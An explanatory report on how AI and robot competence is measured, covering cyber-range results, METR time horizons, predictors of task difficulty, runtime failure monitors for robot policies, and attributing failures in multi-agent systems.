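After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

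Twelve runs without a failure support a success rate above 78 percent on this network, under test conditions that favored the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than they should have had. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a company that fights back. They do show that Sol's string of failures didn't predict how its successors would perform.

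The pace of improvement varies with the difficulty of the task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares the same two generations on attacks against real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". The gain a tester measured would therefore have ranged from 49 percentage points using only the easy challenges to zero using only the elite ones.

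METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, so a statement about what the best models can't do may be badly wrong after two or three releases.

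Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its newly enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test gives little more than a lower limit on its ability.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for errors in the human times, which sometimes come from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a stated horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

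Time horizons are also measured on benchmark tasks, which may differ from the work a model does once deployed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated using METR's measure with those that OpenAI and Google report from their internal research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons for those models from other scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only an enormous error in the inference would close the gap.

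Last year's test is still good evidence if a company runs the same model with the same tools on the same kind of work. It is no longer good evidence when people apply it to a newer model, or to the old model in a better scaffold. A test report is therefore of little use later unless it records the model version, the tools, the budget and the date.

### Predicting success on a particular task

Even a fresh and representative average gives the same forecast for every task, like the invented forecaster who always said 0.6. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. Used as the forecast for each question, that figure has an AUROC of 0.5.

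A time horizon does a little better because it takes into account how long a person needs for the task. But human time is a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take half an hour. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with human time. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

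Zhou and colleagues use many more features. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, covering fields of knowledge, skills such as logical reasoning, how unusual the question is, and how much work it bundles together. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and added a 19th rating for how hard each answer is to guess. They then recorded which questions each of 15 language models got right, and trained a simple statistical model for each to predict success from the 19 ratings.

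They compared this with two methods that work directly from the wording of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate language models.

| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

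The methods perform about equally well on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the summary of the words does slightly worse than chance, presumably because it relied on phrases that happened to accompany easy questions in its training data. The ratings keep most of their predictive value and stay well calibrated, with calibration error rising only from 0.01 to 0.04. They lose more on the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Models have since become far stronger, so today's would need even harder questions. The study covers only questions with text answers and leaves out robots.

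For coding agents, Ge and colleagues adapted *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each problem a difficulty. The probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)).

When the sum of the two abilities equals the difficulty, the probability of success is 50 percent, and when it exceeds the difficulty by 1, the probability is 73 percent. Difficulty is normally estimated from many agents' attempts at a problem, but a new problem has no attempts to use. The researchers therefore trained a second model to estimate difficulty from a task's bug description, existing code, tests and correct solution.

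On new tasks from four familiar benchmarks, the best version reached an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.84. Using each agent's past average as the prediction gave 0.66 to 0.73. On two benchmarks that were new to the method, it scored 0.70 and 0.74, against 0.57 and 0.64 for the averages. These figures aren't comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues because Ge and colleagues pooled strong and weak agents, which lets the averages score above 0.5 by ranking the strong agents first.

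The method is better suited to people who design benchmarks than to people who assign work, because someone deciding whether to give a real bug to an agent doesn't have the correct solution and may not have the tests. When based only on the task description, a language model's ratings still beat the averages on three of the four benchmarks (0.79 against 0.72 on the best known), but they scored 0.71 against 0.72 on the fourth, which is about making programs run faster.

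*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a similar drop on unfamiliar tasks across 17 benchmarks. It compared the predicted order of difficulty with the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best predictor scored 0.40 after training on similar tasks and 0.23 on a new benchmark. Predicting from the length of the task text alone scored about 0.1 in both cases.

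Such predictors can make testing cheaper, which matters when results go out of date so quickly. One full run of a coding agent on a checked version of SWE-bench costs $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues estimated the ability of a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold before it had attempted any tasks, and their estimate was as good as one from about ten randomly chosen tasks. This advantage was gone by about 40 tasks. A completely new model has no past results from which the method can estimate its ability, so testers must run it on some tasks before they can forecast the rest.

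## What can be learned while the machine is working?

Once the warehouse robot sets off, it collects evidence that no simulation or test could have included. If a pallet blocks the aisle today, the robot's camera may detect it, or the robot's measured position will at least be further back than it should be. A *monitor* is a check that runs during the task and raises an alarm when something differs from what was expected. The expectation can come from the robot's world model, its designers' assumptions, or records of earlier runs.

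### Comparing observations with predictions

The rollouts behind a forecast also predict where the robot should be at each moment. Suppose they put it 7.5 metres along the aisle after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The robot needs a way to tell an ordinary delay from a sign that its model is wrong. Conlon and colleagues use the *surprise index*, which is the total probability of all the observations that the model makes less likely than the actual one:

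SI(*e*) = ∫ *p*(*E*) d*E*, taken over every *E* for which *p*(*E*) < *p*(*e*)

Here *p* is the predicted distribution and *e* is the observation. The index runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising). If the prediction is bell-shaped, the positions less likely than the observed one are those further from the average on either side. For a robot at 6.5 metres, their probabilities add up to 0.32, which is unremarkable. The total is 0.046 at 5.5 metres and 0.003 at 4.5 metres.

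The designers choose which quantities to monitor, such as the robot's position along each axis. The software computes an index for each and takes the lowest. A low value shows that the model and the world have parted, but not whether the parcel will be late. To find that out, the software has to simulate the rest of the trip, which is slow. In a later study by the same team, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), a check took 0.003 seconds on average and a full reassessment took 46 seconds. The team therefore uses the cheap check to decide when to run the expensive one:

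1. Before the start, the software simulates the task, stores the predicted state for each moment and reports an outcome score.
2. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment.
3. If the lowest surprise index falls below a threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current state, including any obstacles the robot has discovered. It then replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.
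4. Otherwise the old score stands.

In the delivery experiment with craters and dust, this *event-triggered* assessment helped the robot when the obstacles had moved. When they stayed where the map showed them, reassessment brought no gain over a single forecast at the start. Conlon and colleagues ran 100 deliveries in each condition, with a threshold of 0.05. They monitored how many craters and dust patches lay within ten squares of the robot, so an alarm could come before the robot reached them.

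A second experiment gave the robot one fixed destination. The researchers added obstacles at step 10 and removed them at step 30, or did the reverse. The robot's confidence fell when obstacles were added and rose when they were removed. An aisle that is emptier than the map suggests is as surprising as one that is unexpectedly full, so the robot needs the new simulation to tell whether its chances have improved or worsened.

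The 2024 study tested seven thresholds between 0 and 1. A simulated wheeled robot had 60 seconds to reach a goal, and its map omitted the rough patch and the wall on its path. The robot never reassessed itself at a threshold of 0 and did so almost constantly at 1. Higher thresholds were correlated with lower error in its reports (−0.75) and a larger share of time spent computing (0.86).

The researchers measured error by comparing the robot's scores when it reassessed itself occasionally with those it would have reported by reassessing itself at every step. They did not compare the scores with how often the robot reached the goal in time. Both methods use the same simulator, so a fault in it could make every score wrong without increasing the measured error.

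Two other choices make the results look better than they would in a warehouse. The task clock stopped while the robot reassessed itself, but a single 46-second pause would leave a real robot only 14 seconds of a 60-second limit. The researchers also kept the predicted standard deviation at 1 metre or more, so that small deviations would not all count as surprises when the model was overconfident. With that minimum and a threshold of 0.05, the robot would have to be almost 2 metres from its predicted position to set off an alarm, in an arena 4 metres wide.

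Tests on a real robot gave the same pattern as the simulations. The surprise index was lower when the robot met sandbags or a cardboard box that were missing from its model. In ten demonstration runs, a box blocked the path and the robot reported "very bad confidence". A supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. The supervisor was the study's first author, so the runs are weak evidence of how other people would respond. The box also carried a printed marker that let the robot identify it and add it to the model. A robot that couldn't identify the obstacle would simulate the rest of the trip as if the aisle were clear and report good confidence, and its surprise index would soon fall again.

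### Checking the designers' assumptions

A monitor can also check directly whether the conditions the robot was built for still hold. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) listed every assumption behind a simple robot, and they call their method *assumption-alignment tracking*. Israelsen and colleagues thought it impractical to make such a list for a complex robot.

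Their simulated robot had to find its charger in a maze within a time limit, using an overhead camera. One part of its software drew a map, another planned a path and a third drove the wheels. Each part relies on assumptions. The mapper needs a camera with little noise and a scene in which nothing else has the robot's colour. The planner needs a path to exist, and the controller needs wheels that drive straight. For nearly every assumption, the researchers wrote a checker that returns true or false at each moment. Other checkers test what the software produces, for example whether the map stays consistent and whether the robot approaches the charger at the expected rate.

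To turn these answers into a forecast, the robot starts with the time the trip should take if every assumption holds. It then finds the 15 past moments whose pattern of violations is most like the present one, and scales the planned time by the ratio of actual to planned time in each of those runs. If the warehouse robot's planned time were 50 seconds, a past run that took 1.3 times as long as planned would give a forecast of 65 seconds, which misses the 60-second standard. The robot combines the 15 forecasts, giving the closest matches the most weight, to estimate the probability of arriving on time.

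The researchers ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, with various combinations of camera noise, camera distortion, wheel bias and altered speed. Runs with more violations tended to be slower, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers then used two mazes as the robot's past experience to forecast its success in the other two. Unlike the threshold study, this study compares the forecasts with whether the robot met its standard.

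Even at the start, the checkers were substantially better than chance at ranking successes above failures. A forecast based only on the robot's speed and progress so far did worse early on but eventually became very good. Combining the checkers with this forecast worked best overall. This makes sense because a noisy camera can be detected at once, while its effect on progress takes time to build up.

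The study tested the robot in new mazes but with familiar kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a fault unlike any in its records. The self-assessment also required a lot of code, more than 2,700 lines compared with 1,100 for the robot's behaviour. Gautam and colleagues found that fewer checkers would be enough, since violations tend to occur together. After a tenth of the mission, every subset of checkers they tried performed about equally well.

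Assumptions that have no checker are a harder problem. The researchers didn't write a checker for the assumption about the camera's position and angle because it was too difficult to test, and designers can't write one for an assumption they never noticed. If such an assumption is false, a check on overall progress may still detect the consequences, but only after they have begun to slow the robot down.

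### Detecting failures in learned policies

Many newer robots run on a *policy*, a neural network that has learned from human demonstrations to turn observations into actions. A *vision-language-action model* is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate". Nobody wrote down what such a network assumes, and it may have no world model to compare with reality. Researchers therefore look for signs of trouble in the network's inputs, outputs or internal activity.

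*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called FIPER that raises an alarm only when two signs coincide. The first is a series of unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs. The copying error is low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones, so it serves as the score. The second sign is uncertainty about what to do, which FIPER measures by how scattered the policy's possible action sequences are. It uses entropy instead of variance because variance can also be high when the policy generates two very different but equally good routes, such as one on each side of an obstacle.

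Both scores need a threshold, which is hard to set because each check during a run is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a robot checks once a second for 60 seconds, and a sound run has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold at each check. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, the chance at each check would have to be about 0.09 percent. Real checks aren't independent, since a robot that is behind schedule at second 20 is usually still behind at second 21, so the true figure would be lower than 95 percent, but it could still be far above 5 percent.

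*Conformal prediction* solves this by treating the whole run as the unit. In its simplest form, researchers record the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and set the threshold so that only, say, 5 percent of new successful runs should ever cross it. The method doesn't assume that checks within a run are independent, but the new runs must come from the same conditions as the old ones, and there must be enough old ones. FIPER's two real-robot tasks each had ten successful runs available. An eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of reaching the highest score of all, so the lowest false-alarm rate that one such threshold can guarantee is about 9 percent.

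Römer and colleagues tried three kinds of threshold on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. The table gives averages over a range of settings. Alarm time is given as a share of the longest run allowed and covers only the failures FIPER caught.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time of alarm | Guarantee on false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant level for the whole run | 59% | 87% | 45% | yes |
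| A band that varies over time but covers the whole run | 72% | 84% | 47% | yes |
| A separate level for each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% | no |

The researchers chose the separate levels because they best balanced accuracy and speed. Each level wrongly flags about 5 percent of successful runs on average, but the chances add up over a run, as in the arithmetic above, and FIPER interrupted 35 percent of the successful runs. Even the guaranteed versions interrupted 13 and 16 percent, presumably because some test runs were in altered conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover. No version guarantees anything about missed failures, because the calibration uses only successful runs.

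*SAFE* (2025) detects failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. Its detector is a small network trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks, in the hope that failure produces similar activity across tasks. Averaged over four simulated benchmarks, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the figures were 0.87 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common. On three of five benchmarks, the conformal thresholds also produced false alarms on new tasks at a higher rate than the researchers had set.

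Most detectors give a single score, which doesn't show an operator what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break the activity of the robot's neural network into features they can match to recorded facts, such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the monitor reports that the robot decided to close the gripper too early. On one policy in simulation, these named features separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.991.

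### Credit for waiting

Such high scores can mislead because of how researchers usually record the runs. A successful run stops when the robot succeeds, whereas a failed one continues to the time limit. In the warehouse, an alarm that simply went off at second 61 would be perfectly accurate, catching every late delivery and never interrupting a punctual one, but it would be useless as a warning.

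In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how far this effect extends by replacing FIPER's scores with a clock that has no sensors and calibrating it the same way. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm, where 0.5 is chance. The last column, on which a clock scores exactly 0.5, covers only runs that were still going a quarter of the way to the time limit and counts only alarms raised by then.

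| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER at the quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks, but this doesn't mean that FIPER only measures time. Römer and colleagues had also proposed *time-weighted accuracy*, which gives less credit for later detections. On that measure, the clock never significantly beat FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks. At the quarter mark, however, FIPER was not far above chance on the tasks where Li and colleagues could measure it.

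The researchers confirmed the cause with a different policy and 816 new simulated runs. Changing only whether runs stopped at success raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97. In a further test with 1,248 runs of equal length, they added camera images to a monitor that already had the time and the robot's movements. The images raised AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that such monitors give useful early warning.

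Detectors can be scored more fairly. To address this problem, the SAFE researchers cut all simulated runs of a task to the length of the shortest before computing AUROC. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores a detector's verdict at each moment and compares when it raised the alarm with when the failure began.

### How many alarms are real?

A manager who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the run will fail. The detection rate doesn't answer this, because the answer also depends on the base rate. Suppose 5 percent of deliveries fail, and the monitor catches 90 percent of failures and gives a false alarm on 10 percent of sound runs. In 1,000 deliveries:

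- 50 fail, and the monitor catches 45 of them.
- 950 succeed, and the monitor interrupts 95 of them.

Of the 140 alarms, 45 (32 percent) are real. If 30 percent of deliveries failed, the same monitor would give 340 alarms, of which 270 (79 percent) would be real. So when the robot fails less often, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are real. FIPER's most sensitive threshold catches 91 percent of failures but also raises an alarm on 35 percent of successful runs. At a 5 percent failure rate, only about one in eight of its alarms would be real.

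An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on if a failure costs far more than an interruption. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches, *S* the saving from stopping a failing run and *C* the cost of stopping a sound one. Acting on every alarm beats ignoring them all if the false-alarm rate is below

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* × *S* / *C*.

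Suppose stopping a doomed delivery early saves 30 seconds and stopping a sound one wastes 90. If 5 percent of deliveries fail and the monitor detects 90 percent of those failures, it saves time overall only if its false-alarm rate is below 1.6 percent. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, it saves 1,350 seconds and wastes 8,550 over 1,000 deliveries. But if stopping a failing delivery also saves a parcel worth ten minutes of work, *S*, the time saved per stopped failure, becomes 630 seconds and the false-alarm limit rises to 33 percent.

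In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) derive a fuller version of this formula and apply it to two vision-language-action models in simulation. When an alarm went off, the robot stopped and started again. They found that even a detector that caught every failure at the first step could tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

Real monitors fell well short. One that counted the steps since the robot's arm last moved noticeably had a break-even rate of 1.0 percent on one of the models. The researchers had set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but the rate on new runs was 7.25 percent. For a monitor modelled on SAFE, also set for 5 percent, it was 26.5 percent. In the two main conditions, where 11 to 14 percent of runs failed, the researchers found no evidence that any monitor lowered costs compared with never intervening. The SAFE-style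 monitor did lower costs in three of six tests with a weakened robot that failed more often.

These results depend on what the researchers penalized. They set the penalty for a restart at ten times a typical successful run, although the step-counting monitor still did worse when they made that penalty much smaller. Every failed run ran out of time, and nothing broke. A monitor that stops a robot from knocking over a shelf would have a much larger benefit to weigh against its false alarms.

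### Missed failures and late alarms

A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour will miss a failure that looks normal. People who labelled the failed runs for SAFE found that some seemed fine until time ran out, so they could only mark the last moment as the point of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that checks separately for erratic behaviour and for steady but useless behaviour. A statistical test catches actions that change abruptly from one moment to the next, and a model that reads images checks whether the robot is making progress. According to the same work, these two categories may not include every kind of failure, and combining detectors can increase false alarms.

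The monitor misses some failures because it relies on the same faulty estimates as the robot. If the warehouse robot's estimate of its position drifts by a metre, its observations can still match its predictions as it drives to the wrong spot, and the surprise index will stay high. The event-triggered experiments didn't test this, since the simulator or an external camera system gave the robot accurate positions throughout.

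Other failures happen too fast. A robot that moves at 0.75 metres per second and checks itself once a second can travel 75 centimetres between checks. During a 46-second reassessment, it could cover the whole 30-metre route. *ReAP* (2026) tries to gain time by estimating the risk of a policy's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. Its training data record only whether each run failed. For a failed run, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, regardless of when the mistake occurred, so a rising score does not necessarily show when the run went wrong.

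An alarm can also come before the failure and still be too late to prevent it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state at regular points in each run, then restarted it many times from each point to see whether the robot could still succeed. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50 percent. For one of the models, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any recoverable point if the robot carried on as before. In those 14, the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. The step-counting monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average, long before the time limit but usually after any recoverable point had passed.

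The response matters as much as the timing. In one short recovery script, the robot paused, let go of the object if necessary and backed away before trying again. When the robot could also follow this script, 34 of the 66 runs had a recoverable point. The same script reduced the number of recoverable runs for the weakened robots, so an operator can't assume that an intervention is harmless.

A monitor on its own also can't show whether an anomaly will affect the outcome. A strange object beside the aisle may be irrelevant, and a robot that has fallen behind may have time to spare. The methods in this section address this in different ways. Event-triggered assessment simulates the rest of the task, assumption tracking uses what happened after similar violations, and FIPER also requires the policy's actions to be uncertain. The finished run could confirm or refute each method's estimate, but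 if a supervisor stops the robot after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could find out because a simulator can return to an earlier moment and continue without the intervention, which isn't possible in a real warehouse.

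## What does a finished run show about competence?

Once the robot has stopped, the warehouse manager may want to know whether the parcel arrived in time, why the run went as it did, and what to expect of the next delivery. The manager can answer the first question with a clock and a tape measure. Explaining the result requires a record of the run and some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and predicting the next delivery also requires data from other runs. Frasca and colleagues designed their humanoid robot's software to keep such a record. It stores every goal and action in a tree, with each step's status and the reason it succeeded or failed, so that a person can ask about them later.

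### Did the run succeed?

The robot's log can be wrong, so suppose the manager puts a camera at the drop-off point to check each delivery. The camera accepts 95 percent of good deliveries, but also 20 percent of bad ones. If 80 deliveries in 100 are good, it accepts 76 good ones and 4 bad ones. The total of 80 happens to be right, even though the camera is wrong about eight deliveries, the 4 good ones it rejects and the 4 bad ones it accepts.

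In a busier month only half the deliveries are good. Out of 200, the camera accepts 95 good ones and 20 bad ones, or 57.5 percent. The true rate has fallen by 30 points and the measured rate by only 22.5, so the camera hides a quarter of the decline. A manager who knows the camera's error rates can correct for this:

true success rate = (share accepted − share of bad runs accepted) / (share of good runs accepted − share of bad runs accepted)

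The corrected rate here is (0.575 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.50. A person has to inspect a sample of the parcels to find the error rates. The correction recovers the overall rate but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

It also assumes that the checker makes errors at a constant rate, which is doubtful when the checker is a language model. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that people use such models to judge code when automatic tests are missing or incomplete, and that the models may favour work that resembles their own. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge, which had received a false cue from a supposed expert before it started, failed the run anyway. A single case doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that a judge can collect the right evidence and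 still reach the wrong verdict because of something in its instructions.

### What one run implies for the next

Suppose the manager's experience with the robot amounts to eight successes and two failures. A common way to turn such a record into a forecast is the *Beta distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible success rate *p* is. With *a* successes and *b* failures, the plausibility of *p* is proportional to

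*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1),

and the average, which serves as the forecast for the next run, is *a* / (*a* + *b*). To update the forecast, the manager adds each new run to the counts.

| New evidence | Successes | Failures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 3 | 0.73 |
| One success | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 20 runs, of which 10 succeed | 18 | 12 | 0.60 |

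One failure moves the forecast four times as far as one success because the manager thought a failure only a quarter as likely as a success. The failure lowers the forecast by 0.07, which is less than the manager's initial uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.12. Twenty further runs with only ten successes are much stronger evidence and lower the forecast to 0.60. It stays above the 0.50 success rate in those runs because the earlier record still counts.

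One run should change the forecast less when the forecast is based on more earlier runs. After a failure, a forecast of 0.9 should fall to 0.82 if it is based on ten runs and hardly change if it is based on a thousand. Frasca and colleagues' software stores a single success probability for each action, which doesn't show how many runs it is based on, although they mention that the software could store a distribution instead.

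A single run can prove that a machine has a capability or a weakness. If a robot tips over while turning on a ramp, any earlier claim that it couldn't is false, though the fall gives little information about how often this will happen. An engineer may still be right to fix the fault before measuring its frequency if a falling robot could injure someone.

Leaving bad runs out of the count distorts this forecast just as it distorts a test before deployment. A delivery that failed because someone had dropped a pallet in the aisle belongs in the count, because pallets will turn up again and some of the successes probably came on days when the aisle was unusually clear. If the manager excuses six of the ten failures in the last row of the table and keeps all ten successes, the forecast is 18/24, or 0.75, instead of 0.60.

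### When a person takes over

If an operator takes over from the robot halfway down the aisle, or a supervisor stops the run after an alarm, nobody learns what the robot would have done alone. Statisticians call this *censoring*, meaning that the measurement ended before the result of interest appeared.

Suppose an operator takes over in 10 of 100 deliveries, and the robot completes 85 of the other 90 on time. The robot's success rate is then between 85 percent, if all ten interrupted runs would have failed, and 95 percent, if all ten would have succeeded. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the interrupted runs. Leaving them out gives 85/90, or 94 percent, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is unlikely, because operators tend to step in when a run looks bad.

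A more cautious operator might take over in 30 of 100 runs, with the robot completing 68 of the other 70. The robot's success rate without help could then be anywhere from 68 to 98 percent, while the rate that excludes interrupted runs rises to 97 percent. The robot seems to improve because a person is doing more of its difficult work. Norton and colleagues list interventions among the events worth measuring in self-assessment, but the number of interventions depends on the operator's caution as well as the robot's competence.

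If the parcels are cheap and nobody can get hurt, the manager can learn more by asking the operator to hold back in a random half of the cases where they would normally step in. The results indicate what would have happened in the other half if the operator had not stepped in. This would be unacceptable where a failure could injure someone, and the next best option is to repeat the run in a simulator.

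### Replaying the run with one change

*Counterfactual replay* means restoring a recorded run in simulation, changing one thing and letting the run continue. For a takeover at second 30, the procedure would be:

1. Load the recorded positions of the robot, the parcel, the obstacles and the people at second 30.
2. Remove the takeover and let the robot's own software continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times, because sensor noise and people's movements vary.
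4. Replay the run with the takeover as well, to check that the simulator reproduces what really happened.

If the simulator is accurate and the robot arrives in time in 70 of 100 replays, the manager can estimate about a 70 percent chance that the takeover was unnecessary.

That proviso holds only if the log contains everything that affected the run (including the robot's internal state), the engineers replay the same version of its software, and the simulated floor and motors behave like the real ones. People are harder to replay because they react to the robot. In the recording, a worker may have walked across the aisle because the robot had stopped. If the simulator repeats the worker's recorded path while the robot keeps moving, the two will collide, although a real worker would have waited. Step 4 can't detect this error, because it tests the simulator only on the events that took place.

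Medicine has a similar problem, since doctors can't go back and order a different test for a past patient. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) explains that benchmarks for diagnostic AI agents are therefore built from old records, and that information that exists only because someone knows the diagnosis can reach the agent. Five tests found no such leak into the simulated laboratory results, but the simulations did lose information. One kind kept 16 to 62 percent of the signal in the real results, and another kept 70 to 84 percent, so an agent could miss a diagnosis in a replay that it would have made with the patient's real results.

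### Finding the cause

Replay also gives a way to define the cause of a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, applied this idea to *multi-agent systems*, in which several language-model agents with different roles take turns working on one task. An agent's action is a *decisive error* if the run failed but would have succeeded with a correct action in its place. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

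The researchers gathered 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts identified the agent and the step responsible for each. This took the experts 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the cases. The work was difficult partly because several agents often made mistakes in the same run. The experts also sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

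Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the cause of the failure from the log. They showed a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half it judged to contain the error until one step was left. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 percent for identifying the step where the error occurred.

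The logs in the earlier collection recorded what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes at least 21 percent of the failures in that collection impossible to explain. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records and software that can rerun each system. The model looking for a failure's cause could search the record with tools. In one version, it also restarted the system from the suspect step to test its theory.

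| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Better records produced the largest gain, while reruns added only three points on the step and less than one on the agent. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now far behind the best, so current models may do better. But a perfect score would mean only that the model agreed with the experts, who did not always agree with one another. Their first judgements scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

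The two benchmarks also define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 5 and a checking agent misses the error at step 7. Zhang and colleagues blame step 5, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they blame step 7, since the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both answers are reasonable, since an engineer might improve either agent, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark the other wrong.

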